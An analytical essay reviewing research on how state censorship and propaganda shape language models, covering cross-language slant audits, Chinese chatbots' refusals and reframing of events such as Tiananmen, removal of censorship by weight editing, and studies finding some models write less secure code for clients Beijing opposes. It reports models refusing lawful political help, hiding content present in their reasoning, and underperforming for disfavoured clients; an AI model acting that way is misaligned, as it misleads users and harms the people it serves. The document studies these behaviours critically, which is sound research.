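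It then used language models as judges to cover 828 questions about six countries. The share of Chinese-language answers that were more favourable to China was 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, the larger model had the higher share. Some of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The judges could be biased, but the results hardly changed when the team corrected them using a sample labelled by humans.

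A judge had to pick one answer from each pair, even if the two were nearly the same, so the 88 percent figure measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. It doesn't mean that 88 percent of Claude's answers in Chinese were propaganda.

The comparison between languages also can't show that state media is the cause. The questions about other countries rule out that these models are just more positive in Chinese overall. But Chinese people may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, even without a script. Critical posts may also be missing because they were deleted or because people stayed silent, and this experiment can't separate that from the effect of scripts. Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

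Researchers' questions, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, may not resemble what people really ask. The team therefore took 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The models were again more favourable in Chinese.

The team estimated that only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In about half of these, the user asked ChatGPT to write something, often for school or work. Such requests may spread the slant further than one person's questions would, because other people will read the text without knowing where its opinions came from.

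### Thirty-seven other countries

If state media cause the slant, it should also appear in the languages of other countries that control their press. The team looked for languages with at least 70 percent of their speakers in one country, so that one government would have most of the influence over what is written in them. This gave 37 countries, excluding China, from Sweden and Norway to Vietnam and Turkmenistan. For each country, they asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models about 134 questions on its leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language.

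The less free the press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour the government. In countries with a very free press, answers in English and the local language were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern generally held when the team used other measures of press freedom, and when it used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. It didn't appear when the team asked about the United States in the same languages, so answering in Turkmen or Vietnamese didn't make the models more positive about every government.

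This is only a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from Sweden in many other ways, including how much text they put on the web. The team also found signs that vaccine schedules can affect models' answers in much the same way. This suggests that any institution can influence a model by publishing a lot of consistent text in a language few others write in. A health ministry that does this may improve the answers.

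### Newer models

The models in the paper were old by the time it came out. Solomon Messing, one of its authors, repeated the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Messing reports that all of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, press freedom and favourable answers had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89).

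The newer models also completed many more of the state phrases, but part of this increase may come from differences in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens and the older ones only 64, and the instructions also differed. Comparing the two kinds of phrase within each model is safer, and the newer models still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

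*Cross-Model Audit* points out that a model praising the Chinese government in both languages will show only a small gap between them. Messing therefore compared nine models with one another in each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. Some of its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The earlier model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the questions about China.

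Unlike the original paper, the rerun leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions about the 37 countries, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. DeepSeek's results therefore cover only about two thirds of those questions, probably the less sensitive ones. Developers can also add refusals and official phrases in post-training, so DeepSeek's answers don't show what its pretraining text alone would have produced.

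### Slant is different from loss of ability

The six studies measured slant, meaning whether a model's answers favour one side. None of them tested whether state text makes a model worse at mathematics, translation or programming than it would have been with better data.

There is some reason to expect that state wording in training text doesn't make a model less capable. The text is grammatical Chinese and a small part of the total. If a tenth of a model's training documents were in Chinese, for example, those with state wording would make up about 0.16 percent of the corpus. The most slanted models in the original audit were also the larger and generally more capable ones, and Messing found that two years of progress hadn't removed the slant. This suggests that a model can become much more capable without becoming less slanted.

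Yang and Roberts's test on news headlines is the only one of these experiments to measure accuracy at a task, and the model trained on the censored encyclopedia did slightly better. That encyclopedia was also 16 times larger than the uncensored one, so the extra pages may have made up for censorship making each page less useful. Training on equal amounts of text from each encyclopedia would test this.

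Slant and error overlap. A model whose training text never mentions a dissident can't give the date of his arrest, which is a gap in its knowledge by any standard. An answer that calls China's local elections fair is also wrong in the view of most political scientists outside China. But training on uncensored text doesn't always prevent such errors. When the team asked about those elections, the version of Llama 2 trained on ordinary web pages answered that they were fair and that China had a multi-party system. The answer from the version trained on unscripted newspaper articles at least mentioned that the government could influence the results.

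Li and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy, although their models consulted state media while answering rather than training on it. They asked four models which country 251 disputed territories belong to, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with Wikipedia. Access to Wikipedia made the models more accurate in seven of eight settings, as expected when Wikipedia was also the answer key. Access to state media made them less accurate in 8 of 16 settings and more accurate in only two. The models were old, and Wikipedia is a questionable standard for who owns disputed territory. State media also have strong reasons to mislead about territorial disputes, so there is little reason to expect the same result for chemistry.

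A more direct test would cost little by the field's standards. Researchers could evaluate the team's three versions of Llama on ordinary exam questions in mathematics, programming and reading, and on questions about Chinese history that have definite answers. If the versions differed only in their history scores, the harm would be confined to the subjects the state cares about.

### The models were American

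All the commercial models in the paper's main audits came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese state doesn't regulate either company, and neither has any reason to flatter it, but their models had learned the state's wording from the web. Yang and Roberts warned in their 2023 essay that censored text could affect models built in democracies, and the audits provide the best evidence so far that it does.

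Developers outside China also train on censored Chinese text, which weakens the argument that censorship puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage. Any developer who wants a model to speak good Chinese has to use much the same web pages, though a Chinese company may use more of them. If Chinese documents made up 30 percent of its corpus and 5 percent of an American rival's, documents with state wording would be about 0.5 percent of the first corpus and 0.08 percent of the second. But when someone asks about Xi Jinping in Chinese, both models will rely heavily on what Chinese pages say about him, and the share of those pages with state wording could be nearly the same in both corpora.

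The two companies would probably see the result differently. A Chinese developer has to satisfy censors anyway, so a corpus that already praises the Party may save it some work in post-training. For an American developer, the same slant is an unintended fault that its staff could easily miss if they test the model mostly in English, but the company is free to correct it once someone points it out.

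Publishers in democracies may be making the problem worse, because many newspapers charge for access or block the programs that collect training text, while state media are usually free. Li and colleagues found that outlets under editorial control supplied 39 percent of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Most of the recent increase came from independent public broadcasters blocking the crawlers. This category is broad and has included Voice of America since 2025, but under the 2022 labels the share still rose from 33 to 82 percent. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, so English-language models have plenty of other text to learn from.

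Chatbots that search the web have a similar problem. They often send users to state media because prominent Western outlets are behind paywalls, according to a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD 2026). Paying for access to newspapers might fix this, but cleaner training text wouldn't.

Authoritarian developers would be at a clearer disadvantage if they had to work mainly in a small language whose text their own government dominates. State-controlled outlets supply almost 5 percent of Belarusian-language web pages, a far larger share than Chinese state outlets supply of Chinese-language pages. Even in Belarusian, a foreign company would have to train its model on the same pages, and a developer in Minsk could add as much Russian and English text as it liked.

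## Chinese chatbots on political questions

OpenAI and Anthropic picked up the Chinese state's wording by accident. Chinese companies also work under rules that forbid certain answers, and their chatbots often decline to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A chatbot may do this because bad training data kept it from learning what happened, or because its developers trained it not to tell. The developer would need better text to fix the first problem, but the second can occur even when the data is good.

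### What Pan and Xu asked

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine language models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Each question had the form "Please tell me about" followed by a person, event, law or organisation. They took these subjects from posts that censors had deleted, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nearly all the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

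An answer counted as wholly inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. The table gives results for questions in Chinese. Ernie Bot's error rate is the sum of figures in the paper's supplement.

| Model | Year tested | Refused | Wholly inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | about 8% |
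| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | about 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% (OpenAI's only) |

The Chinese and American models differ much more clearly in refusals than in accuracy. BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave wholly inaccurate answers about as often as the American models. But if the error rates are shares of all replies, including refusals, BaiChuan was wrong in about a fifth of the answers it attempted, and DeepSeek in about a third. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, though much of that difference came from refusals. When refusals are excluded, ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote about as much as GPT-4 or more.

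Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccurate answer. In the first, which they call refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. The second is avoidance. When asked about internet censorship, one model left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". The third is fabrication. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

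The answer about Liu seems to result from a lack of training data. Language models often make up facts about people who hardly appear in their training text, and a censor would have no obvious reason to want a model to call Liu Japanese. The answer about the Great Firewall looks more like an official script. Pan and Xu's accuracy score puts both answers in the same category, so it can't be used to measure how much a model has learned.

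### Missing text or deliberate training

Pan and Xu made three comparisons to test whether missing text could explain the results. They first asked the questions in both Chinese and English, expecting models to do worse in Chinese if censorship of Chinese text was the cause. The models refused more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its English answers. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, its English answers changed too, although less than its Chinese ones. A company that trains on more Chinese text could therefore end up with a model that has gaps in both languages. Other tests disagree about which language is worse. Willison (2024) relays a finding that Qwen 2, from the Chinese company Alibaba,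 refused over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found that DeepSeek passed five of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and only one in English, and suggested that its makers were aiming propaganda at foreigners. Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, decided what counted as a pass.

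The second comparison used 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, China's law against domestic violence and Xi Jinping. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these. Poor engineering or different commercial aims would presumably have affected answers to all the questions, so Pan and Xu doubt that either is the main explanation. But text missing from the training data could still explain the difference, because censors also concentrate on sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu also relied partly on judgement when choosing the questions, and classed the Great Chinese Famine as less sensitive but not the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it.

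Third, Pan and Xu compared the models by release date. ChatGLM, which came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused to answer much less often than the other Chinese models. A single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference.

The researchers conclude that regulation may be an important factor but that their study doesn't prove it. They observed finished models and couldn't change the rules to see what happened. A better test would require a company to release two versions of the same model, and none has.

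### The same request in two countries

A different experiment avoids the problem of missing facts by asking models for help instead of information. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. They gave the requests to four current Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 Max, and four American ones. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

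| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi supplied a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, and organising a petition takes much the same skills in both countries, so the main reason can't be a lack of knowledge or a general tendency to avoid politics.

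The Chinese models refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with criticism. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 42 percent of requests to express criticism of it. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar priority, with censors tolerating much criticism but removing posts that might bring people together. Liu and colleagues argue that rulers tolerate criticism partly because they learn from it, so a chatbot that refuses to help write it leaves the government less well informed. This loss of information may be small, because the company still receives the user's request and the user can write the complaint without help.

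The models refused so much criticism even though they could tell it apart from organising. When asked to classify the requests instead of acting on them, the three models that never refused this task recognised 95 percent of the purely critical ones as criticism. The developers may have set a broad boundary for refusals to be safe, or the models may have extended a narrower one on their own.

The effect of setting a request in China on refusals was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, the models refused less and deflected more, for example by sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Such replies made up 23 percent of answers to political requests in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting them as refusals reduced the difference between the languages but did not eliminate it.

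The experiment can't show which stage of development caused the refusals. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests, but found inconclusive evidence that Chinese models are especially strict about politics. Changing the place names is the better test because it compares each model with itself.

### From refusing to reframing

A fluent answer that repeats the official account doesn't alert the user that something is missing, as a refusal does. Guang Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested for both behaviours in nine open-weight models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. One answer described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility a training centre.

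The team followed Alibaba's Qwen models through four generations, using a language model to judge each answer.

| Model | Answers that favoured the official account | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

The newer models also wrote about four times as much, so they had more chances to include a phrase that a judge might object to. They differed in size and design too, so training for political purposes is only one possible cause of the trend. Across all nine models, one judge found official framing 3.2 times as often in Chinese models as in the others, but a second judge put the ratio at 1.6. With only two models from outside China, the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for a language effect was stronger, since every model, including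 the two from outside China, favoured the official account more often in Chinese.

Reframing also affected accuracy. Of the answers that favoured the official account and misstated or omitted facts, 57 percent invented or relabelled something. Of the other faulty answers, 13 percent did so, and most omitted facts. Both judges missed more than half of the slanted answers that human experts identified, so reframing may be more common than the table shows, although the experts often disagreed with one another.

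Not every Chinese company has moved from refusing to reframing. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small, from France. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies that don't want to depend on foreign suppliers, so it profits if Chinese models look unreliable. But it published its method and sample answers, so others can check the scoring.

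The slant can appear in answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to the internet. CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, found that Chinese models' answers about human rights, political opposition or surveillance also included phrases from Beijing's official rhetoric, such as those stressing non-interference in internal affairs.

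Other developers may pass the slant on unintentionally through distillation. Aleph Alpha found the Party line in 17 percent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, from the American chip company Nvidia. It blames about 3,500 training examples from DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million in total. That is fewer than one in 2,500, so I would want to see Nvidia's model retrained without them before accepting the explanation.

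### Whether the facts are still there

Sometimes a model writes a factual answer and a separate filter then removes it, which does not damage the model itself. Censored Planet, a laboratory that studies internet censorship, gives an example in which Baidu's chatbot produced an account of the Cultural Revolution and the service then blocked it. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* compared early Chinese models on their makers' platforms and on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, and found that two of them, Qianwen and Baichuan, gave different answers in the two places.

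Other restrictions are in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so they remain when someone downloads the model. To study these restrictions, researchers have to look for signs that the model contains information missing from its answers.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's final answers with the reasoning it writes out first. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. It gave no answer on 12 topics (1.9 percent). On another 72 (11.1 percent), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China.

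The model clearly changed the subject in those 72 cases, but the keywords in its reasoning were already in the question, so they don't show that it knew anything about the topic. Qiu and colleagues also gave the reasoning to a second DeepSeek model, had it write the answer, and looked for words that the original answer lacked. These included "transparency", "fact" and "improve". This is better evidence that the original answer left out content from the reasoning, although two models can word an answer differently without any censorship. About a quarter of the prompts on historical issues triggered censorship, yet the reasoning and answers remained similar. The researchers think the reasoning itself may have strayed from the question, which the comparison would not detect.

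A more direct test is to remove the restriction and compare the model's answers. The company Interpretic AI did this in October 2026 with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, using Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that a language model judged 98 of the original model's 113 answers to sensitive questions (87 percent) to be censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to 4.

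Editing weights, unlike further training, doesn't give a model new text to learn from. If the altered model gives correct details about Tiananmen, it probably learned them before the edit, and Alibaba's later training only kept it from stating them. But Interpretic measured whether the answers were censored, not whether they were correct, and it warns that an answer with real content may still be wrong. Interpretic also distributes the altered model, so it benefits from a dramatic result. It didn't say which model graded the answers or whether people checked the grades, and nobody else appeared to have repeated the test by the start of November.

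Another company, Hirundo, evaluates and repairs open-weight models for clients. It reports that further training cut a Qwen model's rate of censored or slanted answers from 46.6 to 4.0 percent on Hirundo's own test. Willison similarly reported in 2024 that retrained versions of Qwen 2 seemed to have lost their censorship. These results are weaker evidence of what the original models had learned, because the added training could have supplied some of the facts.

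Tests of unmodified models also suggest that they retain the facts they censor. The research project SpeechMap found in 2025 that Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese and also in English, but only some of the time in Finnish. If the same model answers accurately in Finnish, the facts can't be missing, though SpeechMap measured willingness to answer more than accuracy.

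Together, these tests make it likely that current Chinese models have learned the main facts about famous events such as Tiananmen, which foreign text covers at length. The tests provide much less evidence about obscure events. Pan and Xu's list includes a 2013 protest in Pantu, a village near Xiamen. If censors removed nearly every post about it and few foreigners wrote about it, removing a model's restrictions won't recover the facts. Researchers could grade an altered model separately on famous and obscure events, and the difference in scores would give a rough estimate of how much censorship has reduced the model's knowledge.

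### What a political rule does to human ratings

Companies can teach a model to keep quiet through human ratings in post-training. A rater sees two answers to one question and picks the better one. The company then fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, so that

chance of choosing answer A over answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Next it trains the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from how it wrote before. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

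new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β is larger if the company wants the chatbot to change less.

Suppose that before this stage a chatbot gives an accurate answer about Tiananmen three times as often as an evasive one. If raters choose freely and four out of five prefer the accurate answer, the odds of an accurate answer rise from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1 when β is 1, so the chatbot gives it 92 percent of the time. Now suppose a rule requires raters to prefer the evasive answer, and 19 out of 20 obey. The odds fall to 3 to 19, and the chatbot gives the accurate answer 14 percent of the time. Under the same rule, lowering β to 0.5 gives the ratings more weight, and the accurate answer appears less than 1 percent of the time.

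The formula still includes the odds of each answer from before the chatbot was trained on the ratings. That training made the accurate answer rare but did not reward erasing the facts behind it. This would explain how a small change to the weights could bring the facts back into the chatbot's answers.

The ratings also become less useful to the company. On ordinary questions, a high rating means that the rater found the answer good. When raters have to follow a political rule, it may only mean that the answer was politically safe, so the company can't tell from the ratings whether its chatbot explains Chinese history well. If the company wrote the rule itself, it can take the rule into account when it interprets the ratings, or ask raters to score accuracy and compliance separately. The problem is harder if raters are guessing what the authorities want. One rater may reject any mention of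 protest while another accepts it, and the company can't tell whether their ratings reflect fear or honest opinion.

The reward model may then extend that caution to questions no rater saw. Pan's question about visiting the Great Wall, which failed at the mention of Mao, may be an example, but a keyword filter could also have caused that failure.

Pan and Xu mention that political conditions can affect human feedback as well as training text, but they didn't measure this. The closest evidence comes from a China Media Project investigation, described by CEIAS, that got Qwen3 to produce instructions for its own answers. For questions about China, these included "Keep the answer positive and constructive" and "Avoid any negative or critical statements". For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, they changed to "neutral and objective". Raters may have worked from similar rules, but a model can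 also generate a plausible rule to explain its habits.

### American and Russian models

American models also refuse political requests. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, they refused 23 percent of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere. Nearly all the refused requests were for help organising people. The American models refused only 0.5 percent of requests to express an opinion, while the Chinese models refused a third. An American developer might reasonably worry that helping someone organise a protest in Beijing could get that person arrested, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was the reason for the refusals.

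Concern for the user is a less convincing explanation for refusing to criticise a dictator. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, a short machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes research in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic ones. The entry gives no rates, so the results can't be compared with the figures for Chinese models.

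Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political refusals from ordinary safety refusals. They reduced each politically sensitive prompt to a harmless question that asked only whether the model could answer questions about the subject. They counted a refusal as censorship because the question contained nothing dangerous. Most of the seven American, French and Chinese models they tested censored to some degree. The method may count some refusals caused by clumsy safety training as political, but the results show that a refusal alone is poor evidence of state control.

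Russia would be a useful comparison because its government also restricts political speech, but Pan and Xu, Liu, Guang Yang, Ko, Yadav and their colleagues tested no Russian models. Yadav and colleagues used tweets censored in Russia and other countries, but their results show how foreign models treat Russian subjects and are not evidence about Russian developers.

Researchers could test whether developers mainly follow their own government's rules by asking Russian and Chinese models the same questions about both countries. If so, a Russian model should refuse questions about the invasion of Ukraine and answer those about Tiananmen, while a Chinese model should do roughly the reverse. If both models avoided both subjects, general caution would be a better explanation. The researchers would also have to know what each model was built on, because a Russian chatbot based on a Chinese open-weight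 model could have inherited that model's refusals to discuss Tiananmen.

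## Code written for politically sensitive clients

A Chinese chatbot trained to avoid the subject of Tiananmen is unreliable on Chinese history, but that training may not harm its other work. The case that censorship degrades models would be much stronger if the training also damaged work unrelated to politics. Researchers at several security companies believe they have found such damage. When they asked Chinese models to write ordinary software, the code had more security flaws if the prompt named a client that Beijing dislikes.

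### DeepSeek-R1 and a control system in Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 by CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity firm. The researchers ran the published model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could interfere. They wrote 50 programming tasks and named the client in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. One version told the model that it was generating code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They paired each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, including one that named no client, for a total of 6,050 prompts. They sent each prompt five times, which came to 30,250 requests per model.

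Another language model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5. A human analyst scored 85 of the answers to check it, and the model was right about whether code was vulnerable 91 percent of the time. When the prompt named no client, 19 percent of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

That is a difference of 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more programs with a serious flaw in every hundred. Nearly three quarters still had none. In relative terms the increase is 43 percent, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%" and, in its introduction, "up to 50%". A rise of 50 percent would have taken the rate to 28.5 percent. VentureBeat reported that R1 generates up to 50 percent more insecure code, which a hurried reader could take to mean that half the code is insecure.

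Luck may explain part of the difference. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 programs. If the client made no difference and the true rate was always 19 percent, the worst of the 120 clients could still reach about 25 percent by chance. The Tibetan control system is probably one of the worst, since its rate comes closest to the headline figure. CrowdStrike's better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, each led to significantly less secure code. The Communist Party objects to all three subjects, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. But CrowdStrike doesn't give the average rate for each subject, which would be more informative than the single example.

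The judge's mistakes could create a false gap only if they depended on the client. If it misjudged 9 percent of the sound programs and 9 percent of the flawed ones, the true rates would be about 12 and 22 percent, so the real gap would be slightly larger than the measured one. The mistakes could depend on the client because a program written for a Uyghur group may contain the group's name, and the judge is a language model whose own associations with that name could affect its verdict.

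In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website, using a prompt with several sensitive terms, and got an app called "Uyghurs Unchained". It had a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every result had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

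CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but published only their rates for prompts that named no client. Readers therefore can't tell whether an American model would also write worse code for a control system in Tibet, and without that comparison it is hard to blame the 8-point difference on Chinese political training.

### One app for four clients

Hirundo, the company that retrained a Qwen model to remove most of its censorship, ran a narrower test with a stricter measure of security. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that Hirundo repeatedly had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the client in the system prompt changed: an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor, a Hong Kong democracy group, or a neutral baseline with either no client or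 a local football fan club.

Hirundo then used BaxBench, a public benchmark that attacks the running app with ready-made exploits, so nobody had to judge whether the code looked safe. An app counted as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded, and as leaking if any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets. The leaking apps typically checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user. The Russian news site SecurityLab gives the results before and after Hirundo retrained the model.

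| Clients compared | Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese defence contractors | Exploitable | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral client | Leaking | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| American defence contractor and neutral client, with an instruction to write secure code | Exploitable | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

The original gaps are 11, 10 and 15 points, which Luria reports as relative increases of 19, 28 and 27 percent. All three are statistically significant but imprecise. With 190 apps for each contractor, the true gap between them could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 21 points. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half of the apps failed even in the best case. Trusting this model would therefore be nearly as risky for a Chinese contractor as for an American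 one.

The comparison between the two contractors is the fairest because only the country changes. A Hong Kong democracy group differs from a football club in much more than its politics, so a democracy group in Canada would have been a better comparison. Hirundo also switched between two measures and two baselines. Having several clients and measures allows more comparisons than the three in the headline, and some pairs will differ by chance.

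*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports further limits that Hirundo acknowledges. Hirundo deliberately chose extreme clients, and it picked the task with the clearest gap from a small trial of eleven tasks. Concentrating a large test on a promising task is reasonable, but the result is little evidence of how the model performs on other tasks or for less extreme clients, such as a dentist in Ohio.

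### What changed after retraining

Hirundo retrained the model to remove its political alignment. According to SecurityLab, the retraining used no programming tasks or client descriptions from the experiment. Afterwards, none of the three gaps was statistically significant. Luria concludes that the weakness is in the model's weights and that political alignment causes it.

The first conclusion is true, but it doesn't show whether politics caused the difference. Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt, so the difference had to come from the weights, even if its cause was a harmless quirk.

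The second conclusion would be important, but the evidence is thin. The gap between the contractors fell from 11 points to 1, but with samples of this size, a change that large would happen by luck about one time in six. The change for the Hong Kong group is harder to dismiss, since luck would produce it only about one time in fifty. But retraining also made the code safer for neutral clients, reducing the share of their apps that leaked from 37 to 30 percent, so it did more than remove a bias against Beijing's opponents. In one of the other comparisons, the retrained model still wrote significantly worse code for the American contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the type of organisation now mattered instead of the country.

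On ten other programming tasks, the retrained model produced working apps about as often as the original, and attacks succeeded about as often too. This may be the most useful result for judging model quality. If political training had made Qwen3-Coder a worse programmer in general, the model would probably have improved after Hirundo removed that training. It barely improved, although removing the training might not restore an ability it had already damaged.

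### Attempts to repeat the findings

The consulting firm Booz Allen, a large contractor to the American government, ran a third test in 2026. Its *What’s in America’s Code?* compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt named an American federal agency as the client, the vulnerability score rose by 130 percent for Qwen3-Coder. It rose by 20 percent for one of the two models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, and by 5 percent for the other. It did not rise for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 or for Claude.

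This supports Hirundo's finding about Qwen3-Coder, but 130 percent is much larger than 19 percent. Part of the difference may come from the measures used. If an app had three flaws instead of one, a count of flaws would triple, but Hirundo would still have recorded one exploitable app.

Booz Allen's sample was also small. The firm made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them, because the models refused so many requests. That is less than one scored program on average for each of the 1,080 combinations of five models, eight tasks and 27 clients, although the firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times. Refusals can also bias the comparison. If a model refuses an agency's simpler requests and accepts the harder ones, its code for that agency will look worse even if it would write equally secure code for any client given the same task. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions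 around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, lower than Claude's, so a heavily censored model can still write relatively secure code.

A forum user called gersonkroiz and collaborators tried to repeat CrowdStrike's result and saw no noticeable difference between two of the prominent triggers and a control, each tested on 20 tasks, five times per task. They caution that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they have no background in security. Their test was also too small to be strong evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 programs per client, it would have missed an effect as large as CrowdStrike's about seven times in ten.

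Accounts of Hirundo's study conflict. SecurityLab wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on the findings, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication as of 1 November.

All three companies could gain from alarming results, since CrowdStrike and Booz Allen sell security services and Hirundo repairs models for clients. A month after the Qwen3-Coder study, Hirundo released patches for 17 more models built on Qwen. These commercial interests could affect which comparisons a company publicises, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Both models and BaxBench are free to download, so a university laboratory with no product to sell could repeat the work on a larger scale.

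### Why a client's name might matter

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. In the experiment CrowdStrike cites, a model trained to write insecure code began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. CrowdStrike proposes roughly the reverse for R1. If post-training teaches a model to produce negative statements about Falun Gong, the model may come to associate the name with bad behaviour in general, and then write insecure code when the name appears in a request.

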